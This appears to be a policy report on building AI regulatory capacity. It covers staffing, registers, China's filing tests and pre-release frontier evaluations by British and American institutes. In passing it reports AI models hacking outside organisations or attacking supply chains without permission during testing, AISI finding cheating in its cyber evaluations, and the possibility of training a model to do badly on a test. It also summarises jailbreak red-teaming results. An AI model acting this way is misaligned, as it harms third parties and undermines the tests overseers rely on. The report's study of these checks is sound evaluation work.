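Special pay scales mainly attract people who want the work and can accept a moderate loss of income. Doubling the EU Office's top salary to $240,000 would still leave it below a quarter of a $1 million pay package. The British institute pays above normal civil service rates, but its success doesn't show how much the pay mattered, because it also had more money, looser nationality rules, more freedom from ordinary bureaucracy and no law to enforce.

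Suppose an agency employs 24 technical staff at $100,000 a year each. Raising their pay by 50% would cost $1.2 million a year, the same as hiring 12 more people at the old rate. The agency should hire if 12 good applicants are waiting, but raise pay if its posts have been empty for a year. It should publish the pay bands, because a manager who can give bonuses privately can also use them to reward convenient findings.

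In a secondment, a company, university or another regulator lends the agency a specialist for a year or two. This is the quickest way to get recent experience of building models, but it also creates the clearest conflict of interest, because the specialist expects to return to their employer. The research von Knebel reviews is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give an ambitious official a reason to be strict. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later joined industry became more favourable to it in their final year in office.

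It seems nobody has checked whether junior testers behave like commissioners in their final year. If they do, short terms are a bad idea, because the final year is half of a two-year secondment but only a fifth of a five-year one. An agency can ban staff from joining the industry for a period after they leave, but this puts off good applicants. A narrower rule would let them take the job but forbid them to deal with their old agency for a year. During a secondment, the state should pay testers' salaries, and testers should not work on products made by their employer or its direct competitors.

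Permanent recruits from industry need some of the same rules. The British institute's senior hires include people from DeepMind and OpenAI, and industry experience like theirs accounts for much of its technical reputation. An examiner who still owns shares in a former employer should sell them or let someone else assess that company's models.

**Fellowships.** Canada's exchange programme aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. Fellows usually cost less than permanent specialists and may later apply for permanent jobs. But they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and von Knebel warns that this kind of temporary help can deepen an agency's dependence on outsiders. One remedy is to require each fellow to leave a working test that a permanent examiner has run alone. If a foundation or company pays the fellow, the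 agency should publish the donor's name and choose the fellow itself.

**University units.** A university can employ testers on its own pay scale, hire foreigners more easily and keep a laboratory running between government projects. A university unit may be the most practical way for a country with only two examiners to get a technical team quickly. But AI companies also fund academic research, so the contract should require the unit to disclose that funding and recuse itself from any case involving a funder. The regulator also needs to keep someone who can question the results.

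**Industry fees** spare the agency from arguing with the finance ministry over its budget every year, but they can make it depend on the firms it supervises. Drug companies' fees pay for a large part of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews. Von Knebel's brief reports that under this system approvals have become faster and safety withdrawals after release more common. This is a correlation, and faster approval also brings useful medicines to patients sooner. The brief also partly blames manufacturers' fees for the failures behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though letting Boeing certify its own work seems to have been the larger fault.

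A fee per filing gives the agency a reason to be lenient. If a team costs $600,000 a year and receives 100 filings, it must charge $6,000 for each to cover its costs. That is painful for the small firm that makes the loan program, and the agency loses $6,000 whenever its strictness discourages somebody from filing. A levy of $15,000 on each of 40 lenders raises the same amount however many systems the agency approves or refuses. The law should fix the levy so that neither the lenders nor the minister can cut it after an unwelcome decision.

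### How many evaluations a team can do

The following figures are illustrative. An institute has 24 technical staff who each work 200 days a year. They spend 40% of that time on other duties, such as briefing ministers, training and answering complaints. A full evaluation of an advanced general-purpose model takes 180 person-days.

24 × 200 × 0.6 ÷ 180 = 16 evaluations a year

The same 2,880 testing days would cover 192 examinations like the loan program's, at 15 days each. The table varies one assumption at a time across a range that seems plausible.

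| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Evaluations | Optimistic value | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 16 | 11 | 32 | 21 |
| Working days each | 180 | 14 | 220 | 18 |
| Time on other duties | 60% | 11 | 20% | 21 |
| Person-days per evaluation | 360 | 8 | 90 | 32 |

The length of an evaluation matters most because the true figure is so uncertain. Repeating existing tests on an updated model might take 90 days or fewer, while a model with unfamiliar abilities might need 360 because somebody has to invent the tests first. In the formula, length has no more effect than staffing, since either doubling the staff or halving the work per evaluation gives 32.

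The British institute's work on Claude Mythos suggests the value of building tests in advance. The institute published its cyber tests within six days, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Thirty people working for six days would be 180 person-days, though the institute may have used far fewer. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network, so the simulation evidently existed before Mythos arrived. The simulation was expensive to build, but the institute can reuse it on the next model.

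Automated testing also saves time, but only on part of the evaluation. Suppose designing the tests, running them and judging the results take 60 days each. If software cuts the time for running them to 10 days, the evaluation takes 130 days and the institute completes 22 a year. Software can also score the answers, but people still have to check a sample, especially in languages where automated scoring is less reliable. Using a scoring model from the company whose product is being tested also creates a conflict of interest, so the institute should use another company's model or an open-weight one, and compare its scores with human ones.

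Assessors' other duties tend to grow without anyone planning it. In late July 2026, within days of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing. If such an incident occupies six testers for 30 working days, it uses 180 person-days, the same as one full evaluation.

The number of posts overstates how much work the institute can do, because posts stay vacant after staff leave. If six of the 24 staff leave each year and each post stays empty for nine months, the institute has an average of 19.5 people at work and completes 13 evaluations. Cutting the gap to three months raises the total to 15, before allowing for the time newcomers need to learn the job. Recruiting faster costs little compared with hiring more people, and it may need only a change of rules.

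### The smallest workable team

A small country whose sector regulators already have inspectors could start with six people at the shared centre: four testers, a lawyer who can run investigations, and a head who also manages contracts. With four testers, two can work on each examination and check each other's work. On the assumptions above, the four have 480 testing days a year, enough for 20 examinations like the loan program's and one full evaluation of a general-purpose model, perhaps an open-weight one that local firms use heavily. With only two testers, the centre would have time for the full evaluation and just four of the smaller examinations.

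This team has to turn down a good deal of reasonable-sounding work:

- Evaluating every new frontier model. Each would consume more than a third of its testing time, and a better-funded institute may already have done the job.
- Approving every system before release. Examining all 100 filings would take about three times the testing days it has.
- Running a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules. By von Knebel's account a sandbox programme often costs a six-figure sum and needs close attention to each company. The EU Office wanted 53 more staff partly to run one, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.
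- Promoting the AI industry, writing the national AI strategy or helping ministries choose chatbots.

Ministers will ask for some of these duties anyway, and the head of a six-person office will find it hard to refuse. The centre's founding rules should therefore require anyone who adds a duty either to supply the staff for it or to state in writing which examinations the centre will drop.

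## Sorting systems by risk: registration, thresholds and standard tests

The shared centre's four testers can do about 32 examinations like the loan program's in a year, if they do nothing else. In a country that uses 10,000 AI systems, that leaves about 9,968 unexamined. The centre therefore has to find out which systems exist and needs a quick way to identify the riskier ones.

### Four ways to draw the line

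Governments can sort AI systems by what people use them for, how many people use them, how much computing went into training the model, or what the model can do in tests.

| Sort by | Example | What it misses | How a firm can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Credit scoring, which is on the EU's high-risk list | Harmful uses that nobody listed, and models with no fixed use | Describe the system as an aid to a human decision |
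| Number of users | 45 million monthly users, where the EU's strictest duties for online platforms begin | Systems with few users and grave effects | Split the product among several brands |
| Training compute | 10^25 operations, above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Capable models trained with less computing, and weak models in sensitive jobs | Under-report, or train a small model on a large one's answers |
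| Measured capability | Completing a simulated cyberattack | Abilities that no test covers, and weak models in sensitive jobs | Train the model to do badly on the test |

Use is the easiest of these to check, because a lender knows that it screens applicants with the loan program. But if a loan officer clicks "confirm" after every recommendation, the program's maker can still claim that a human decides. The EU's AI Act leaves some room for such arguments, because a provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. A regulator can test the claim that a human decides by asking how often the officer overrules the program, since an officer who does so only twice in 1,000 cases is leaving the decisions to the program.

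It is better to count the people a system affects than its users, because user counts can badly understate its reach. The loan program might have 40 users, all lenders, and still assess tens of thousands of applicants a month. The count also has to cover every product that runs on the same system. Otherwise a company can avoid a threshold of one million users by offering the same chatbot under four brands with 300,000 users each.

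Training compute suits a small regulator poorly, despite the appeal of a single number that exists before release. Outsiders have little means of checking the developer's figure. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also have covered no company based in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 4% of the compute and not be covered.

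Thresholds based on measured capability are closer to what people fear from advanced models, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold for testing. For the few models that many local firms use, a small body can borrow results from better-funded institutes.

The government would probably do best to sort the other 10,000 systems by use first, and then by the number of people affected within each use. It should also write the categories down early. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, proposed in 2021 that rules should become stricter as potential harm grows, but ORF, another Indian think tank, pointed out that NITI Aayog had not defined the scale. In a 2025 paper on self-regulation, Mohanty found that Indian stakeholders were still debating whether to classify models, applications or both, and recommended drawing on records of harm in India.

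### What goes into a register

Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared two compulsory registers. Britain publishes its register to show the public how government bodies use algorithms, while China uses its register to control which services companies may offer. The study did not try to judge whether either register works, but the differences between them can help governments decide what kind of register to set up.

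In Britain, central government departments and certain other public bodies file records of the tools they use to deal with the public or make decisions about it. In China, the company that provides the service does the filing. Neither approach quite suits the loan program. If only its maker files, the regulator won't know which lenders use it. If only the lenders file, they may leave out details of the model that they never learned. The maker could file one full description, and each lender could file a one-page notice that refers to it.

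British bodies must fill in a single template with a short overview and a fuller account of how the tool works and whom it affects. Chinese companies must give details of the business, the algorithm and the product, including monthly active users. They must also write a safety self-assessment, using templates that differ for seven types of algorithm. For example, a company that recommends videos must address manipulation and user choice, while a chatbot provider must address misinformation and national security.

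A small regulator could register AI systems with a dozen questions, which should include the name and version of the underlying model. If a foreign developer's update causes faults in a loan program, the regulator can search the same day for every other system built on the same model.

A senior official in each British body is responsible for the accuracy of its records, but no outside authority reviews them, and a body that fails to register faces no formal penalty. Chinese officials review filings and can keep a service off the market, but Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

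**What the public sees.** Britain publishes both parts of the record in a searchable database. China publishes six basic facts about each algorithm, such as its name, owner and purpose, in Word documents that readers have to download and combine themselves. Even so, the Chinese list is informative. By November 2025 it contained 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, 76% of which had registered only one. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* uses official filings to trace who develops models and who puts them into use. A loan applicant should at least be able to look up whether the lender uses a program and what it does.

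Records also go out of date. Chinese companies have ten working days to report a change in what they filed. British bodies decide for themselves whether a change is substantive enough to report, and have no deadline. The loan program's maker might not have reported the update under the British rule, because none of its staff had changed anything on purpose.

Regulators have the most trouble finding systems whose owners never register them. Britain's register had fewer than ten records in 2022, when registration was voluntary, and about eighty by 2025, after it became compulsory. In China, some app stores refuse new apps that have no registration number. Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, which may well attract trivial filings. The app-store rule is a better model for a poorly funded regulator because the stores do the checking. A banking regulator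 could similarly forbid lenders to use unregistered programs.

### From 10,000 systems to 100 inspections

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 registered systems are seriously faulty and that a regulator can inspect 100 systems. If it picks them at random, it will find about two of the faulty ones.

Now suppose it first sends every firm a questionnaire. The answers flag 160 of the 200 faulty systems (80%) and 980 of the 9,800 sound ones (10%). About 14% of the 1,140 flagged systems are therefore faulty, so 100 inspections drawn from this group will find about 14 faulty systems, seven times as many as before. A centre that can manage only 32 inspections would find four or five, compared with fewer than one by random choice.

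The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Questionnaire | Systems flagged | Faulty systems found in 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 1,140 | 14 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 1,180 | 17 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 650 | 25 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 10% | 1,060 | 7 or 8 |

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching every faulty system, because most flagged systems are sound. If questions added to catch a few more faults also flag hundreds of harmless systems, inspectors will find fewer faulty ones. The figures are based on the assumptions that an inspector recognises every fault and that all faults matter equally. Since some faults matter more than others, a regulator should first inspect the flagged systems that affect the most people.

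The questionnaire leaves 8,860 systems unflagged, and 40 of those are faulty. The regulator doesn't know this number and would learn little about it from random checks. If it inspects 100 unflagged systems, it has a 64% chance of finding no faults. It could then conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 260 unflagged systems are faulty, which is more than the total number of faulty systems in the country. It would need to inspect about 640 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40.

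Random checks of unflagged systems can reveal a questionnaire that fails badly. If 10% of those systems were faulty, 20 checks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Setting aside 20 of the regulator's 100 inspections for random checks would reduce the number of faulty systems it finds from 14 to about 11. That seems worthwhile, because a regulator that inspected only the systems it already suspected would never learn which faulty systems the questionnaire fails to flag.

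### The incentive to under-classify

Firms fill in the questionnaire themselves, and they know how their answers affect the classification. Suppose a high-risk classification costs the maker of the loan program $50,000 in tests and delay. If the firm gives false answers to stay out of the flagged group, it faces only the 20 random checks spread across 8,860 systems, a chance of about 1 in 443. Even if a check always exposed the false answers, the fine would have to exceed about $22 million before honesty was cheaper. A small firm could not pay that, so random checks on this scale deter almost nobody.

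Many wrong answers are also honest mistakes. The maker may believe that its program treats everyone alike because the program doesn't collect data on ethnicity and none of the maker's staff have thought about the language of the bank statements.

Asking firms for facts instead of categories helps with both problems. A firm asked whether its system is high-risk has to give a legal opinion on a question in which it has an interest. If it is asked how many applications the system refused last month, it gives a number that the regulator can check against a separate figure from the lender. The regulator then classifies the system itself, and it can change the rule without asking 10,000 firms to file again. It can also make a low-risk classification conditional, so that a firm whose answers prove false after a complaint has to stop selling the system until it passes an examination. Any refused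 applicant could make that complaint, which is a more realistic threat to the firm than a visit from one of 20 inspectors.

### How China files generative AI services

China has gone furthest in applying the same tests to large numbers of AI services. It has far more officials than the countries considered here, but also far more filings.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that companies must make two filings for a generative AI product with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator: an algorithm filing with the national office and a generative AI filing with the provincial office. The 5,822 algorithms above come from the list of algorithm filings. Generative AI filings began after rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and involve much more testing.

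Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The lawyers said that the details kept changing, so practice may differ today, but the main steps were these:

1. The company files its algorithm online, which is largely a formality.
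2. If the service is open to the public, the company tests it and submits a safety report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office accounts through which testers can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the regulator had outsourced this work to outside agencies.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
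5. Once the national office completes the filing, the service receives a number and appears in a public notice.

Provincial offices seem to play different roles. Some of Bit Wise's sources said these offices tested models themselves, while others said they only forwarded the paperwork to the national office. Pi and colleagues also describe repeated consultation and testing with local offices, and note that this part of the procedure has no explicit legal basis.

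This is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied. No company formally fails, and the regulator publishes only completed filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or are still adjusting their models.

A company that builds an application on a filed model has an easier route, which is to register with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings, requires the company to show users the model's name and number. This sensibly saves effort because officials examine the shared model once instead of examining every product built on it.

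| Date | Services filed, total | Applications registered, total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the second from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and the third from the regulator's notice. Companies completed 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October 2026. If each filing took the 15 days of work assumed for the loan program, the 133 filings would have kept about 50 examiners busy for both months.

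The regulator was already struggling with the volume in 2024, when one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering full tests for high-risk models only. Waits seem to have shortened since then, at least in Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

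Many products still break the rules. The first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 of them, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of filings and registrations combined, though the 14,000 may include many kinds of violation besides failure to file.

### The questions and pass marks

The test is in a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but in practice companies have to meet it to complete a filing. Some of the companies that have to meet it also helped to draft it, as the drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

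The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other forbidden content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services, such as those that provide medical information.

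Each company prepares three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

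Without the third question bank, a model could pass by refusing almost everything. This bank includes questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot simply block every sensitive subject.

Companies run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but hardly any did when Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* examined the 2024 draft. The main check on the results is therefore officials' questioning of the model. Provincial offices often wanted more than the minimum. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to reach a refusal rate of 97%. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, described banks of 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

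### What a pass proves

If a model answers 1,000 questions without a failure, its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A tester can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.3% at 95% confidence, but not a lower one. Dividing three by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of this limit.

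| Questions answered with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Bad answers per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

China's main pass mark allows 100 failures in 1,000 answers. A model with a true failure rate of 11% would still pass by chance about one time in six. If its developer can test it on five fresh samples and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 60%. A regulator that relies on developers' own tests should therefore ask for the results of every test run, or select the questions itself.

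An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The standard requires only 20 questions for each of the seven types of violation of other people's rights, or 140 in a bank of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 of them. A model could fail all 70 and still score 93% by answering the rest correctly. Separate pass marks for each group would prevent this without extra testing.

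This arithmetic assumes that the test questions resemble what users ask. If a company has tuned its model on the question bank, a high score may not predict well how the model handles other questions. Agencies in China now train chatbots to pass the tests, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. To make this harder, a regulator can keep some questions secret and replace them often. It is harder to imitate persistent users, who rephrase a question until the model complies. Bit Wise noted that the draft standard's question banks did not require testers to try rephrasing.

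A test that checks answers one at a time would also miss discrimination by the loan program. "Refuse: income too low" would pass because it contains nothing discriminatory. Only a comparison like the examiner's 1,000 pairs would reveal the discrimination. An application can therefore treat one group worse than another even if the model it is built on has a filing number and an excellent score.

Standard tests are much better at detecting a large change than at ruling out rare failures. A tester who sent the loan program 300 minority-language applications before the foreign update and 300 after it would have more than an 80% chance of showing that the drop from 60% to 48% was not due to luck. Software could run this test overnight. The Chinese standard requires a new assessment only after an "important" update, but nobody knew in advance that this one was important.

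### Political censorship

The Chinese system also censors political speech. The national rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the questions that a model must refuse cover only the political and discrimination risk categories.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the other five refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

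Different training data might explain part of the gap, since Chinese websites have been censored for decades. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the others when Pan and Xu asked in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu stress that their study cannot prove regulation caused the refusals. Still, the rules require this behaviour and officials test for it before launch, so regulation is very likely a large part of the cause.

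Another government could use the same procedure with a different list of risks. It could ask every company to file, give them all the same test and offer a shorter route for applications built on a model that has passed. The danger is that a later government can change the list. Unpublished refusals and private rounds of adjustment make this easy, because outsiders never learn which answers officials rejected. A law could limit the tests to harms that a court would recognise, require written reasons for every refusal and give companies a right of appeal. The regulator could also publish test questions once it has replaced them.

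The standard's political focus leaves other risks uncovered. The standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, which included an instruction for developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed this passage in May 2024, and the final standard's list of 31 risks includes none of these abilities.

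## Testing the most capable models before release

China's standard tests count bad answers to fixed questions. They can't show whether a frontier model could break into a company's network, because a break-in takes many steps and a model may fail only because the tester gave it poor tools. To test for dangerous abilities like this, a government has to build a separate evaluation for each one, and it needs the developer's help to finish before the model's release.

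### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the foreign company behind the loan program's model is about to release a successor and gives a national institute 30 days to test it. The evaluation takes 180 person-days, as assumed earlier. How the table divides those person-days is a guess.

| Stage | Person-days | Staff | Computing and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on access | 10 | Lawyer, security officer | None yet |
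| Choosing the risks | 5 | Head of testing, subject experts | The developer's own test results |
| Preparing tests | 45 | Testers, subject experts | Small trial runs on older models |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 35 | Testers | A version without safety filters, and a lot of computing |
| Running the tests | 25 | Testers | The same version, and most of the computing |
| Attacking the safeguards | 35 | Specialists in getting round safety rules | The version customers will get |
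| Judging and reporting | 25 | Testers, subject experts, lawyer | The developer's corrections |

Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so the institute needs nine people. The length of access therefore matters as much as the number of staff, and American officials and companies argued about it in 2026. A May draft of the US order on model testing allowed the government up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The same evaluation would need three people over 90 days or 18 over 14, and a centre with four testers would need nine weeks to complete it.

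The access agreement settles which version of the model the institute gets, whether the developer switches off the safety filters, how many requests testers may send and what the institute may publish. Negotiating these terms could use up the 30 days, so a standing agreement is much better. CAISI, the American testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Its parent institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

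Nobody can test for every risk in a month, so the institute should test for those where a bad result would lead to action, such as warning hospitals and banks about a model's new hacking ability.

Testers have to do most of the preparation before the model arrives. For a cyber test, they build a practice network with planted weaknesses, check that a human expert can get through it, and run older models on it for comparison. For a chemistry test, experts write questions and keep them off the internet so that developers can't train on them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since 2024. Using Inspect saves a smaller institute some engineering, but the institute still has to find the experts.

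A model's score depends heavily on the tools testers give it, such as a command line, the instructions they try and how long they let it work. Testers also need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since otherwise they would be measuring its refusals rather than its ability. In AISI's cyber simulations, Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and its performance kept improving beyond that budget, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A test result is a lower bound on ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. A model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or more computing.

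Staff cost far more than tokens. Ten attempts, at 100 million tokens each, use a billion tokens, so one simulation costs $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The 180 person-days cost about $225,000 if a specialist costs $250,000 a year and works 200 days.

Testers run each task several times because a model may succeed only sometimes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are enough to show that the ability exists, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and a model that failed all ten times could still succeed about a quarter of the time.

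Someone also has to read the records of what the model did. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. If a model looks up the answer instead of breaking in, its score reflects an ability it hasn't shown.

Meanwhile, other specialists attack the safeguards on the version that customers will get. They measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules. A model that can plan a cyberattack is much more worrying if finding a jailbreak takes ten minutes than if it takes an expert three weeks.

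The institute should show the developer a draft of the report before publishing it, so that the developer can correct errors in the report and fix weaknesses in the model. The public report can omit working attacks, but it should state which version of the model the institute tested, how much time and computing power it had, and which risks it did not test for. Otherwise, readers may assume that "no dangerous ability found" covers those risks too.

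In Britain, the release decision belongs to the developer. It can go ahead, delay, strengthen the filters or limit the model to selected customers.

### What the British and American testers have found

AISI evaluated more than 30 models in the roughly two years to December 2025. It shared the results mostly inside government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has published much more since then. The table gives some of the 2026 findings that AISI lists.

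| 2026 | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Much better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattack simulations |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The second model to complete one of these simulations |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight | Cyber ability similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier |
| July | Kimi K3, tested jointly with the American centre | Behind the leading closed US models in cyber ability |
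| September | GPT-6 Astra | In simulations, it attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models |

The cyber results go out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). At the slower rate, a year-old result understates the length of task the best models can complete by a factor of nearly three, and at the faster rate by about six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, these tests are easier than many real attacks because the simulated networks have no defenders watching them.

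The findings on safeguards are mixed. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, and that every model was vulnerable. But CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI's testers, who once found universal jailbreaks in minutes, needed much longer by the end of 2025. Protection still varied between companies. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

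The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits this testing with strengthening safeguards in real products. That's plausible, since AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developers. But the developers were also working on safeguards, and the longer jailbreak times don't show how much of the improvement came from AISI. AISI could settle this by publishing, some months after each test, which weaknesses the developer had fixed.

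Less is public about CAISSI's work. In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Partners have still published some results. AISI published the joint test of Kimi K3, and in October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre.

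FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, a set of questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. The typical model was right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. These scores don't measure how far a model would help a novice make something harmful. Measuring that would take a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine.

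### The American voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. They can then give the government up to 30 days of access to it before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the early access to repair their systems.

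Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not meet it. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers don't participate or 30 days is too short, and notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

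The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline and briefed selected companies on 4 August. It planned to give the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished as of 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same as of 13 October. Companies that missed the briefing may therefore have to decide whether to join before they can read the rules, a problem raised in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Smaller developers have complained, and critics fear that Washington is choosing who gets a head start, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

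The test questions have to stay secret, but the timetable, the rules for joining and the criteria for trusted partners can be published without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Events in June also made the scheme look less voluntary. Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release 12 days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the Anthropic decision apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon and rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Both episodes came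 before the framework was complete, so they don't show how it works in practice, but developers deciding whether to volunteer have surely noticed them.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes two changes. The NSA currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, carry out the assessments, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

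The second proposal is cheap and hard to argue against. The first would bring in more expertise, but the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. Adding an assessor would also use up part of the 30-day window.

### What a test before release can miss

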